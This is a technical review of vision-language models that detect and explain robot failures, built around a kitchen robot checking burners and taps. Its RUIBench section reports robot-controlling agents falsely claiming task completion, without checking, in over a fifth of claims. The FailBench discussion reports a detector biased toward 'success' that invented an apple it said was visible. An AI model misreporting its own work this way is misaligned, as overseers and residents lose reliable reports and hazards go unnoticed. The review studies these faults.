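| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
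| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detector | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detector | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The best mean score, 0.77, corresponds to about one wrong verdict in four. Gemini 3 Flash's scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the source, so a developer who tested it on only one source could overestimate or underestimate its reliability.

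The kitchen failures are the closest of these tests to a household robot's work, and Gemini 3 Flash detected only 12 of the 30 recorded failures. RoboFAC-7B detected all of them, but only because it labels almost everything a failure. Thirty recordings are too few for a precise estimate, and the result also depends on the settings. Gemini 3 Flash detected 17 of the same 30 in a second run with settings that made its output as repeatable as possible.

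### Visible movement and physical contact

In the assembly recordings, a person steers a robot arm that aligns, pushes and twists parts on a task board. The 13 detectors averaged 0.52 on these recordings, barely better than guessing, and none exceeded 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that the models may lack knowledge of this board, or that the parts are too small and the movements too precise. In the runs with repeatable settings, Gemma-4-31B reached 0.61 on the same recordings, and 0.65 when a program blacked out everything except the relevant part of the image. At 0.65, a detector would still be wrong about a third of the time.

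Navasardyan and colleagues conclude from their results that detectors do well when the outcome depends on which object moved, and badly when it depends on whether two things touched, gripped or locked together. The low assembly scores fit this, but the general claim is based on recordings they reviewed by hand. They did not label every failure by type, so they have no separate accuracy figures for movement and contact.

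Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, provide separate evidence that models struggle with small differences. They showed models two frames from a robot's work and asked which was closer to completing the task. Gemini 3 chose correctly 54.7% of the time on eight simulated kitchen tasks, where guessing gives 50%. Earlier methods for tracking progress averaged 73% when the frames were more than seven seconds apart, but fell to 56% as the interval shrank. These percentages are not comparable with the table above, because choosing between two frames is a different task from judging a whole attempt.

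In the pasta kitchen, a detector should therefore be able to tell fairly easily that the pasta is in the bowl or that the stool has moved. The three shutting actions are harder to check. A door resting against its frame looks much like a latched one, and a knob just short of "off" looks much like one at "off". The tap is easier if the robot asks about the water instead of the lever, because a running stream is visible from further away than the lever's position.

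### The bias toward "success"

Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B and found that when in doubt, it tended to conclude that the task had succeeded, often after identifying what was unclear. That makes errors at this rate more of a problem than if most were false alarms. After one failed attempt at stacking, the model's reasoning ended: "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No."

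In another recording, an apple fell from the gripper on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, yet a verification step in the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it. In a third case, some grapes seemed to be between the robot's fingers from one camera angle, but the other two cameras showed them still on the table. The model answered "success", which shows that extra cameras don't help if the model relies on the most favourable view.

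The model also seemed to base its answer on the robot's movements instead of the result. It counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. A detector that makes this error could easily count a stove knob as turned when the robot reached towards it and rotated its wrist without gripping anything.

This evidence is limited because Navasardyan and colleagues followed no fixed procedure, read only a small share of the errors, and state that these observations have no statistical support. They also studied the reasoning of only one model, and two of the specialised detectors are strongly biased towards answering "failure". Still, the low catch rates on the kitchen failures are what one would expect from detectors biased towards answering "success", a bias that causes missed failures in an end-of-task check.

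Longer reasoning may not remove the bias. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, which suggests that its errors weren't simply due to too little reasoning on difficult cases. But difficult cases probably lead to longer reasoning anyway, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the same model reasoned for longer about the same recording.

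### Training, cropping and voting

In *FailBench*, all five specially trained detectors scored lower than the general models from which their developers had started, by 0.002 to 0.088. Guardian had the smallest drop, but only because of its results on two sources that its own developers had built. On the other 11 sources, it scored 0.596, compared with 0.639 for its starting model.

Some of these detectors had scored much higher in their developers' tests. RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 960 of the 1,204 recordings in that test were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored 79.7%. On a balanced sample of 60 recordings, it flagged all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes, giving it a balanced accuracy of 53%.

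Training works when it uses the failures of the robot that the model will later judge. Sudhakar and colleagues let a robot's control program attempt each task repeatedly from the same starting positions, then paired frames from its successes with frames from its failures. A model fine-tuned on these pairs chose the better frame 93.6% of the time in simulation and 90.0% on recordings of real robots. It reached 91.4% in simulation with objects it had not seen in training. When they trained it on successes alone, its accuracy at telling success from failure dropped by 26%. A manufacturer could do the same for a household robot by recording many shutdowns that went wrong, although the appliances in customers' homes would vary more than the objects in this test.

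Navasardyan and colleagues also tried cropping. One model received four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and drew a box around the area that would show whether the task had succeeded. A second model then judged the cropped recording. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, the mean score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. It helped most in wide scenes where the outcome depended on a small object, and the score on one such simulated source rose by 10.7 points. The score on assembly rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

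Cropping carries an extra risk in a safety check because it can remove hazards from the image. For example, a box around the bowl leaves out the burner and the puddle. The robot would have to draw a separate box for every condition on its list, then check the uncropped image for anything else.

A majority vote among the three strongest detectors scored 0.78 and cost about three times as much as the best one alone, which scored 0.76. If their errors had been independent, the vote should have scored about 0.83. On assembly it scored 0.55, below the best single detector; a majority vote can't recover a detail that most of the models miss.

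### Why RoboJev's 95% and FailBench's 77% are compatible

RoboJev's headline balanced accuracy, 95.2%, comes from 268 recordings of one robot model, a low-cost arm called the SO-101. Chen kept these recordings out of training, along with two of the eight tasks. But some training recordings came from the same physical environment, so RoboJev had already been trained on the arm and its surroundings. On 459 recordings from laboratories and robots absent from its robot training, RoboJev scored 78.2%, close to the best mean in *FailBench*.

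Chen ran other models on the same two sets. The last three in the table received four frames from the main camera, while RoboJev and its starting model received ten.

| Detector | SO-101 (balanced accuracy, %) | Unfamiliar labs and robots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| RoboJev's starting model | 88.1 | 79.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9 | 73.9 |

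RoboJev's training on robot recordings added 7 points on the familiar arm, the SO-101, and nothing elsewhere. The specialised detectors showed the same pattern. But familiarity explains only part of the difference between the columns. The general models, which did not have RoboJev's training, also did far better on the SO-101, which suggests that recordings of that arm are also easier to judge.

Navasardyan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash but none of the newest large models, so their results may be out of date. In the table, the much newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 still had average error rates of about 22% and 26% on the unfamiliar recordings, though they might do better with more frames. Newer models may already do better on the SO-101. On recordings from the same collection, the best score in *FailBench* was 0.80 with full frames and 0.83 with the background blacked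 out, although its sample covered only one control program and a different mix of tasks.

The second column is the more realistic guide for a household robot, because every customer's kitchen is new to it. RoboJev's probabilities also became less accurate on unfamiliar robots, so a threshold that works in the laboratory may be wrong in a home.

### When the robot's own agent declares the task finished

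The models described so far judged attempts they had not made. In many robots, though, the same model controls the work and decides when to stop. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two such agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra. The agents controlled simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as setting a table or screwing in a light bulb. A run ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up or ran out of time. A separate program scored the outcome, and the agent was never given the score.

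| Measure (%) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with a claim of completion | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Claims that were false | 26.0 | 21.8 |
| Failed runs that ended with a claim of completion | 82.1 | 70.9 |
| False claims that a fresh judge recognised | 70.2 | 80.9 |
| False claims made without another look | 69.7 | 92.1 |

The agents rarely noticed their own failures. In 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues gave a fresh judge only the final images that the agent had already received, and the judge recognised most of the false claims of success. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model without the history of the run, so the model could often detect the failure from images that the agent had received but not used. Many agents also stopped without looking again after their last action.

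If the judge's catch rate applied to all of Codex's claims, one extra query per claim would reduce the false ones from about 22 in 100 to about 4. But a catch rate doesn't measure how often a judge rejects work that the agent did correctly, and even a judge that always answered "failure" would catch every false claim. Calculating the judge's balanced accuracy would also require its verdicts on true claims.

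The pasta robot could use its record of past actions to decide what to check, since the record shows that it lit the burner. But the robot could give the vision-language model the final images without that record, so that an entry reading "burner turned off" doesn't influence the model's output about the flame.

Checking single actions helped much less. Bai and colleagues added automatic tests of whether each grasp or placement had worked, and these agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. When the agents received the results, the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of completion fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. Each condition had 60 runs and 16 failures, so this is a difference of one run. Automatic retries lowered the share to 75.0%, but they recovered only 2 of 32 failed grasps, and fewer tasks succeeded overall. A robot can place every domino where it meant to and still leave them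 too far apart to topple one another. Similarly, judging each step of a recipe correctly does not establish that the kitchen is safe.

### From "was the instruction fulfilled?" to "is anything unsafe?"

All these detectors judge whether a robot fulfilled an instruction, so higher accuracy wouldn't make them report a burner left lit after the pasta is in the bowl.

The simplest adaptation is to ask about each condition on the robot's list, such as whether the burner is off, the water has stopped, or the door is closed. These questions resemble the ones the researchers tested, because each names an object and a result. But the chance of at least one error grows with the length of the list. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm on 23% of safe conditions, and its errors are independent. With five questions, it would raise at least one false alarm in 73% of checks on a safe home.

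A robot working from a list also won't ask about the puddle, which was not predicted in the plan. To find it, the robot has to ask whether anything at all is unsafe. One clear picture can establish that the pasta is in the bowl, or that the kitchen is unsafe because a burner is lit. But no single picture can establish that nothing is unsafe, because a hazard may be behind the counter or on the floor outside the frame. A "safe" verdict therefore depends on how much of the room the robot has seen, which the detectors described here do not report.

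A safety check also has to handle doubt differently. RoboJev's formula divides all the probability between "true" and "false", so it lacks the third verdict, "ambiguous", that Wei and colleagues' controller can return. A burner hidden behind a pot and a burner with a faint, doubtful flame could both score near 0.5, but the robot should move its camera to see the first and look more closely at the second. Of 200 videos that one person labelled for Chen, 65 did not clearly show whether the robot had succeeded. Chen reports accuracy only for the other 135, where RoboJev was right 93.3% of the time, and warns that neither high confidence nor a low error rate makes it a safety monitor.

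The test recordings also differ from what a robot would see in a home. Every robot in *FailBench* is an arm with a two-fingered gripper working at a tabletop. None moves around a room, and most sources use a fixed external camera pointed at the work. A mobile robot has to choose where to stand and look, and the detail that shows whether the task succeeded may be almost invisible from a distance. In a T-shirt-folding task from Bai and colleagues, a 2 cm misalignment covered only about eight pixels in the robot's head camera. The gap beside a door that hasn't quite closed could cover even fewer pixels from across the kitchen.

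## Explaining failures from the robot's sensor record

A robot that has only the verdict "burner on" can tell that it must act, but not how. An explanation identifies which step went wrong, why, and what would fix it. If the gripper missed the knob, the robot should try again, but if the valve is broken, trying again won't help.

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) measures how much an explanation of a failure helps a language model plan a repair. In simulated tasks where an action had gone wrong, the model's repair plans succeeded 79.1% of the time with an explanation and 41.9% without one. In one example, a robot can't put a mug into a coffee machine because a cup is already there. The planner moves the cup first if it is given this explanation, but otherwise repeats the original plan.

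### Turning the sensor record into text

After a run ends, REFLECT converts the robot's recordings into text that a language model can search. The recordings include colour images, depth, sound and the robot's state, such as whether the gripper is holding something.

An object detector labels the objects in each image, and the program uses depth data to locate them in three dimensions. If an object can change state, the program crops the image to that object and compares the crop with a fixed list of labels using CLIP, a model that gives similar vectors to images and text that match. The list for a burner contains only "toggled on" and "toggled off", so the program has to give a very low flame one of those two labels.

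Geometric rules then determine the spatial relations between objects. For example, object A is "inside" object B if they are less than 5 cm apart and over half of A's measured points lie within B's outer shape. The objects and relations form a scene graph, whose nodes are objects with their states and whose links are spatial relations. To keep the graph small, Liu and colleagues include only objects relevant to the plan and objects spatially related to them.

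For sound, the program cuts out the stretches above a set volume and compares each one with a list of possible events. If f₁(s) is the vector for a stretch of sound s, and f₂(l) the vector for a label l, it chooses the label with the highest similarity:

C(s, l) = f₁(s) · f₂(l) ÷ (‖f₁(s)‖ ‖f₂(l)‖)

Sound can reveal running water, a dropped object, or a burner turning on while hidden under a pot. But the formula always selects a label from its list, so a noise that isn't on the list gets the wrong label.

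This record is too long to search efficiently, so the program makes two shorter versions. The event summary keeps each moment when the scene graph changes, a sound starts or stops, or a subgoal ends. A subgoal is one step of the high-level plan, such as "put the pot on the burner". The subgoal summary keeps only the last moment of each subgoal.

### Finding the step that failed

GPT-4 reads the subgoal summary and judges whether each subgoal was satisfied. When it first answers "no", it receives the event summary up to that point and explains what happened. In one simulated run, the robot tries to put a pot on the fourth burner, but its gripper is empty. The event summary includes the sound of something dropping eight seconds earlier, and GPT-4 correctly concludes that the robot dropped the pot on the way.

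If all the subgoals were satisfied but the task still failed, the plan was probably wrong, so GPT-4 compares the plan and the final state with the goal. In another run, the robot put the pot on the fourth burner but lit the second. GPT-4 identified the mismatch, and the repair plan was to turn the second burner off and the fourth one on.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on RoboFail, a dataset they built from 100 simulated and 30 real failures. They injected the simulated failures by hand, ten for each of ten household tasks. For the real failures, a person steered a robot arm in a toy kitchen. Human raters judged the explanations.

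| Test | Explanation correct (%) | Time of failure correct (%) | Task succeeded after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, faulty action | 88.4 | 96.0 | 79.1 |
| Simulation, faulty plan | 84.2 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Real arm, faulty action | 68.8 | 93.8 | not reported |
| Real arm, faulty action, no sound | 50.0 | 68.8 | not reported |
| Real arm, faulty plan | 78.6 | 78.6 | not reported |

The simulated results are optimistic because the system received the true objects and states from the simulator. In the real tests, sound improved the explanations of faulty actions but made no difference for faulty plans. The percentages imply only 16 real runs with faulty actions, so the improvement from 50.0% to 68.8% amounts to three runs. Using sound also requires a microphone, and *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) had to run REFLECT without sound because its robot had none.

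A newer language model might reason better than GPT-4 over the same record, but it could not recover an event that the sensors missed or the summaries left out.

### Training models on manufactured failures

REFLECT uses ready-made models and needs no training on failures. Its successors train a vision-language model to detect failures and explain them directly from images. Most robot recordings show successes, so much of this work consists of creating examples of failures for training.

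*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) creates failures by changing individual poses or steps in successful simulated runs. Its program, FailGen, can leave the gripper open, loosen its grip on the way, shift its position, rotate it incorrectly or not at all, reorder the steps, or switch the target object. It produced about 49,000 pairs of images and questions from 79 tasks. Because FailGen makes each change itself, it can also write the correct explanation from a template. The trained model answers "yes" or "no" and, after a "no", gives a short reason, such as that the gripper rotated by the wrong angle.

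*AHA* covers only faults in execution and a wrong order of steps. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, add faulty plans and give them a separate test. To check a plan, their model receives the instruction, the plan and an image from before the robot starts. To check an action, it receives the task, the current step, and images from before and after that step:

check of a plan: (starting image, task, plan) → correct or incorrect

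check of an action: (image before, image after, task, step) → success or failure

Checking the plan separately from its execution can reveal a missed grasp even when the plan is sensible, or a bad plan even when the grasp is perfect. To make faulty plans, a language model changes one object, location or state, or a program swaps, deletes or inserts steps. The resulting plan may also contain steps that contradict each other.

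Pacaud and colleagues create faulty actions in simulation by changing the robot's movements so that it fails to close its gripper, misses the object, handles the wrong one, or leaves the right one in the wrong state or place. They can't change movements that a real robot has already made, so for those recordings they either change the instruction or replace the final image with the starting image so the action seems to have had no effect. The training set contains about 20,200 checks of actions and 10,700 checks of plans, including successes.

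*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), a related method, creates all its failure examples by pairing recordings of successful attempts with the wrong instruction. It outputs only a verdict because its developers consider a dedicated classifier more accurate than a model built to write explanations.

Guardian writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This raised its average accuracy from 0.80 to 0.83 on actions and from 0.78 to 0.84 on plans, compared with a version trained only on verdicts. It also increased the time per check from 0.68 to 4.3 seconds, but the delay matters little once the robot has finished its work.

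The explanations in these two training sets come from programs or models. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses explanations written by people, which are expensive. Its model, ARMOR, learns from many recordings labelled only "success" or "failure" and a smaller number with a written reason. For one warehouse robot, the researchers had 3,000 labels from system logs and 600 recordings explained by people. The other failures came from a second warehouse dataset and from simulations made with the *AHA* method.

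ARMOR has one output for the verdict and another for the explanation. Its first attempt at both becomes part of the input for the next round, so each can correct the other. It runs three such sequences in parallel and keeps the one with the lowest value of

uncertainty = entropy of the verdict + 0.1 × mean entropy of the explanation

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible answers. On simulated tasks, three rounds of revision raised the explanation score from 0.475 to 0.717, with most of the gain in the first round.

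The next table gives the share of correct verdicts. Another language model assigns the explanation score by rating how closely the explanation matches a reference.

| Model | Test | Correct verdicts | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | New simulated tasks | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| AHA | A different simulator | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| AHA | RoboFail, real arm | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| ARMOR | New simulated tasks | 0.92 | 0.72 |
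| ARMOR | A different simulator | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| ARMOR | Warehouse with 3,000 labels | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| ARMOR | Second warehouse | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Guardian | RoboFail, actions | 0.86 | not reported |
| Guardian | Its own real-arm test, actions | 0.77 | not reported |

Both models that received explanation scores gave more accurate verdicts in the second simulator than on real robots. Comparisons between models are less reliable. GPT-4o judged 55% of RoboFail correctly in tests by Duan and colleagues, but 80% of RoboFail's actions in tests by Pacaud and colleagues, who used different prompts and images. Guardian's high scores also didn't carry over to the wider range of recordings in *FailBench*, where it averaged 0.63.

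The evidence that Guardian helps a robot recover is better. Pacaud and colleagues let a real arm replan or retry up to three times after a reported failure. The arm completed 44 of 60 undisturbed attempts with Guardian and 34 without it. When people moved or swapped objects during the task, the arm completed 38 of 60 attempts with Guardian and 9 without it. Replacing Guardian with the same base model without failure training reduced undisturbed successes to 28, because that model could not reliably distinguish success from failure.

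### The knob turned, but the burner stayed lit

Suppose the pasta robot's log contains "turn burner off", but the flame is still burning. This could have at least five causes, which need different repairs. The following cases are invented examples from the pasta kitchen.

| Cause | What the record must contain | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper closed above the knob | Gripper height and finger gap; the knob's angle before and after | Find the knob again and retry |
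| The fingers slipped | Finger gap, wrist rotation and the smaller rotation of the knob | Grip again, more firmly |
| The robot turned another burner's knob | Which knob it held, which burner that knob controls, and the state of every burner | Return that knob to off, then turn the right one |
| The valve did not close | A clear view of the knob at "off" and the flame still burning | Stop turning and call the resident |
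| A resident relit the burner | The flame going out and returning, with a person at the hob | Ask before turning it off |

A text record in REFLECT's format would contain the action, the state "burner (toggled on)", and an empty gripper. The record would be the same whether the robot missed the knob, slipped off it, or turned it properly but the valve was broken. A language model could answer that the robot "did not turn the knob far enough". That answer fits the record, but if the valve is broken, the robot will twist the knob harder while the gas keeps burning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their summaries are less effective for failures of low-level control.

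Guardian's before-and-after images have a similar gap because the slip happens between them. AHA was trained to describe failures such as a missed grasp or a missing rotation, but not a broken valve. Duan and colleagues report that its explanations stay close to the types of failure it was trained on, so it would probably attribute a broken valve to the gripper.

An explanation can also be wrong when the verdict is right. Qi and colleagues give an example from the untrained model on which ARMOR is based. The robot failed to lift an object out of a bin, and the model correctly classified the attempt as a failure, but its reasoning described a successful transfer. ARMOR's repeated rounds reduce such contradictions, usually by changing the explanation to match the verdict. If ARMOR wrongly classified the burner as off, further rounds might only produce a better argument for that error.

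Consistency is a poor test of whether an explanation is true. A human annotator examined 300 of Guardian's reasoning traces for Pacaud and colleagues and found that the answer always matched the analysis before it. When the answer was wrong, the initial error was usually a misdescription of the images (68% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset). For example, if the model mistook a flame for bare metal, it could reason validly from there to the conclusion that the burner was off.

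A robot should treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it before attempting a forceful repair. If a burner is still lit after the robot tries to turn it off, looking at the knob distinguishes a missed grasp from a broken valve. After the repair, the robot has to check the flame directly, because even a plausible explanation of why the burner is now off could be wrong.

### When the task succeeded but the home is unsafe

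These systems look for a failed step, a faulty plan or an unmet goal. REFLECT would examine the pasta robot's three shutting actions, since each is a subgoal that can fail. It would not examine the stool or the puddle, because the plan has no step for putting the stool back or keeping the floor dry. If the plan had also omitted turning off the burner, the robot could leave it on, meet every subgoal and get the pasta into the bowl, and REFLECT would have no failure to explain.

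The goals in RoboFail make this problem worse. Four of the ten simulated tasks end with a burner, toaster or microwave on, because Liu and colleagues define success as, for example, a full pot on a lit burner. In their example of the wrong burner, the repair plan turned the second burner off, but the goal didn't require that. A plan that lit the fourth burner and left the second one on would also have counted as a success.

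The dropped-pot example also contains a possible hazard. When the pot falls, its recorded state changes from "filled with water" to "empty", but no entry shows where the water went. The explanation correctly accounts for the missing pot, but a robot that followed it could fetch and refill the pot without checking the floor.

The training data have the same bias. FailGen uses the simulator's success test to select changes that make the task fail, so it would discard a run in which the food is ready but the burner is still on. *I-FailSense* labels the same recording a success or a failure depending on the instruction paired with it, regardless of the room's condition. Guardian can detect a missing step in a plan only if the task requires that step. Qi and colleagues leave predicting safety violations to future work.

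None of these papers tests the changes needed to adapt the systems to end-of-task safety. The simplest change would be to add the safety conditions to REFLECT's goal, such as "the pasta is in the bowl, every burner is off, the tap is closed and the walkway is clear", and always check them against the final state. A lit burner would then leave the goal unmet and trigger an explanation. The scene graph would also have to include the floor, the walkway and everything the robot moved, even objects irrelevant to the recipe. Because Liu and colleagues assume that nothing else in the room changes during the task, the program would need fresh observations at the end to detect a burner that a resident had relit.

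The trained models would need examples of unsafe successes. FailGen could remove the final turn of the knob and keep the runs in which the food is ready but the burner is still on. Guardian's method could take a real recording of a tap being closed and replace the final image with the first, in which the water is running, to show a failed shutdown. This would produce obvious failures but not subtle ones, such as a tap that is almost closed. Pacaud and colleagues found that Guardian caught 96% of actions that had no effect, but only 61% of those that left an object in the wrong state or place. The subtle cases therefore need their own recordings.

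The models would also need a way to report that the record doesn't show the cause, and to request the missing observation. Even then, they could explain a hazard that no condition covers only after another check had found it. But once the robot has noticed the puddle, the record can help identify its source. The video may show that water missed the sink while the robot drained the pot, or that the floor was already wet when the robot arrived.

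## Reading whether an appliance is off or a tap is closed

Lists of conditions, success detectors and failure explanations all depend on readings such as "burner off" or "tap closed". In a picture of a whole kitchen, the evidence for such a reading may span only a few pixels. If the pointer on a burner knob is 30 pixels long in the robot's image and the knob stops 10 degrees short of "off", the pointer's tip is only about 5 pixels from where it should be (30 × sin 10° ≈ 5.2). From across the room, where the same pointer is 6 pixels long, the difference is about one pixel. An indicator light or a thin stream of water may be just as small in the image.

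The meaning of a knob position or indicator light depends on the model of appliance, so a sharper picture isn't enough to interpret it. On some hobs the setting next to "off" is the highest flame, and on others it is the lowest. A small red light may mean that an appliance is heating, that it has power, or that its surface is still hot.

### The control, the display and the physical state

"The burner is off" can refer to the knob, an indicator, or the gas and flame. The table separates these meanings for a few kitchen fixtures.

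| Fixture | Control | Display | Physical state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas burner | Angle of the knob | Usually none | Gas flow, flame, heat |
| Kitchen tap | Position of the lever | None | Water flow |
| Induction hob | Touch field | Digit or light on the panel | Power in the coil, heat of the glass |
| Microwave | Buttons or a timer knob | Screen, interior light | Heating |

Only the physical state can burn someone or flood the kitchen, but the control and the display are often easier to see, and they don't always match it. Gao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *RealAppliance*, built 100 simulated appliances that behave as their real manuals describe. The timer knob on an air fryer turns back to zero on its own, and the fryer stops when the knob gets there. A washing machine flashes an icon when it has finished, so a lit icon doesn't always mean that the machine is running. A gas knob stays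 where a person or robot left it, whether or not the burner is lit.

The position of a knob therefore does not always show whether the burner is lit, as with the broken valve and the failed ignition described earlier. A tap with a worn seal can drip even when its lever is fully down.

The robot also needs more evidence to report that a burner is off than to report that it is on. One clear view of a flame shows that the burner is on. If the robot sees no flame, gas may still be flowing, because the flame may be too faint to see or may have gone out with the valve open. To report "off", the robot needs to see the knob at "off" and no flame.

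### Telling "on" from "off" in pairs of pictures

Ukai, Kurita and Inoue (2025), in *STATUS Bench*, tested whether vision-language models can see such differences at all. From first-person videos of everyday activities, they picked 404 pairs of similar frames in which one object had changed state, such as a light before and after someone switched it on. They wrote a short description of each frame and one of the change. A model then had three linked tasks:

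- Given one picture, choose which of the two descriptions fits it. The model does this for each picture separately.
- Given one description, choose which of the two pictures it fits. The model does this for each description separately.
- Given both pictures, choose the description of what changed.

The ordinary score is the average accuracy on the three tasks, and guessing gives 50%. The strict score counts a pair only if all five answers are right, and the last task has four options instead of two, so guessing gives 0.5⁴ × 0.25, or about 1.6%.

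GPT-4o did best of the eight models, with an ordinary score of 65.7% and a strict score of 10.9%. The next table breaks down its strict results, in per cent.

| Kind of state | Pairs | Both pictures given the right description | All five answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional, such as a door open or closed | 161 | 38.5 | 17.4 |
| Functional, meaning on or off | 107 | 29.9 | 5.6 |
| Other, such as cut or mixed | 136 | 27.9 | 7.4 |
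| All | 404 | 32.7 | 10.9 |
| Guessing | | 25.0 | 1.6 |

GPT-4o got 6 of the 107 functional-state pairs right under the strict score, which requires all five answers to be correct. An end-of-task check doesn't need all five, so this score understates how well the model can read a burner. The middle column is closer to what a robot needs, because it measures whether the model calls a lit burner lit and an unlit one unlit. GPT-4o did this for about three in ten of the on/off pairs, barely more than guessing. It also did worse on small differences, with a strict score of 3.2% on pairs that differed slightly and 15.8% on pairs that differed clearly.

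In 92.67% of the wrong predictions on the first two tasks, the model gave the same answer for both pictures in a pair, for example "an open cabinet" for both the open and the closed one. GPT-4o's ordinary and strict scores on the first task imply that it described both pictures correctly in 132 pairs, gave them the same description in 254, and swapped the descriptions in 18. Each of the 254 pairs adds one right answer to the ordinary score, so a model can reach 64% on that task while hardly distinguishing the pictures.

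A robot with this fault would report "off" for a burner whether or not it was lit. If the manufacturer tested it mostly on unlit burners, it would score well, like the check in the earlier example that always reports "safe". Testing it on pairs of photographs of the same hob, taken from the same place with the burner lit and unlit, would expose the fault.

Ukai and colleagues also found that a model's probabilities often differed in the right direction between the two pictures even when its answers were the same. A model may give "A" a higher probability than "B" for both pictures, but by a wider margin for one of them. They therefore assigned "A" to the picture with the higher probability of "A", and "B" to the other. On the first task, this raised the share of pairs that Qwen2.5-VL got entirely right from 18.3% to 73.3%. Guessing scores 50% under this rule, rather than 25%, because the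 two pictures always get different answers.

A robot could therefore store a close-up of its own burner, known to be lit, ask the same question about that picture and a new one, and compare the probabilities instead of relying on a single verdict. The adjustable offsets in RoboJev's formula correct the same sort of bias, but they are set once for all scenes, whereas a stored picture would correct it for one hob.

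Training on more examples helped less. Ukai and colleagues generated 13 million descriptions of states and changes, mostly with GPT-4o, and trained Qwen2.5-VL on them. The model's overall strict score rose from 5.5% to 7.2%, and it got four on/off pairs right instead of two.

In *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?*, Newman, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP, the model REFLECT uses to label burners, on irreversible changes such as slicing an apple. Choosing among ten descriptions, CLIP named the right object 92% of the time but the right state only 61%. When the wrong options were more closely worded, its accuracy on states fell to 41%. Cropping the picture to the object made almost no difference. They also found that CLIP's text vectors cluster by object, with "whole apple" and "sliced apple" close together. They did not test reversible states, but if "toggled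 on" and "toggled off" are as close, REFLECT's label for a burner depends on a very small difference in similarity.

The models in these two studies date from early 2025 or earlier, and CLIP from 2021, so the scores are poor estimates of what a current model would achieve. The tests of newer models described below cover gauges and the operation of devices. They do not use pairs of on and off pictures, so they do not show whether a 2026 model would still give the same answer for a lit and an unlit burner.

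### Reading a knob like a gauge

A knob is a simple instrument, with a pointer, a scale and a value. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the Google DeepMind model from April 2026, reads instruments in several steps. According to Graesser and Xu, the model first zooms in on the picture, then points to features such as the needle and the tick marks, and runs a short program that calculates proportions and intervals from those points. Finally, it uses general knowledge to interpret the result, for example by reading the unit on the dial. Google developed this capability with Boston Dynamics, whose Spot robot photographs pressure gauges, level indicators and digital readouts in industrial plants.

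| Model | Instruments read correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, with the added steps | 93 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, without the added steps | 86 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 67 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 23 |

Most of the rise from 23% to 93% came from the newer model. Zooming and calculating added only 7 points, but that halved the remaining errors. The figures are Google's own, and Google didn't specify in its announcement how close a reading had to be to count as correct.

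For the burner, the model would mark the centre of the knob, the tip of its pointer and the "off" mark. A program would calculate the direction from the centre to each of the other two points and subtract one from the other:

angle from "off" = direction of the pointer − direction of the "off" mark

The picture has to be taken nearly face-on, because a round knob seen from the side looks like an ellipse and its angles are distorted. Calculating the knob's angle gives a number whose error can be estimated, while a plain "yes" or "no" does not show how close the knob was to the limit.

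Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Motion*, got much worse results with moving instruments. They filmed 54 videos of a dial, a linear depth gauge and a Vernier scale while a testing machine moved them at known speeds. GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash received five frames per second and had to report the value over time. A model passed if its average error was within 5% of the range and its readings had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true values. Only GPT-5.4 Thinking passed in any configuration, and it passed in just two, both with the linear gauge.

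The models often repeated one value while the needle moved, or held a value for several frames and then jumped. On one Vernier scale whose reading was falling, both GPT models reported steadily rising values. The needle was in a different place in every frame the models received, so the sampling rate doesn't explain these errors. The models had no trouble with the digital clock in the same videos, so an appliance with a numeric display may be easier to read than one with a pointer.

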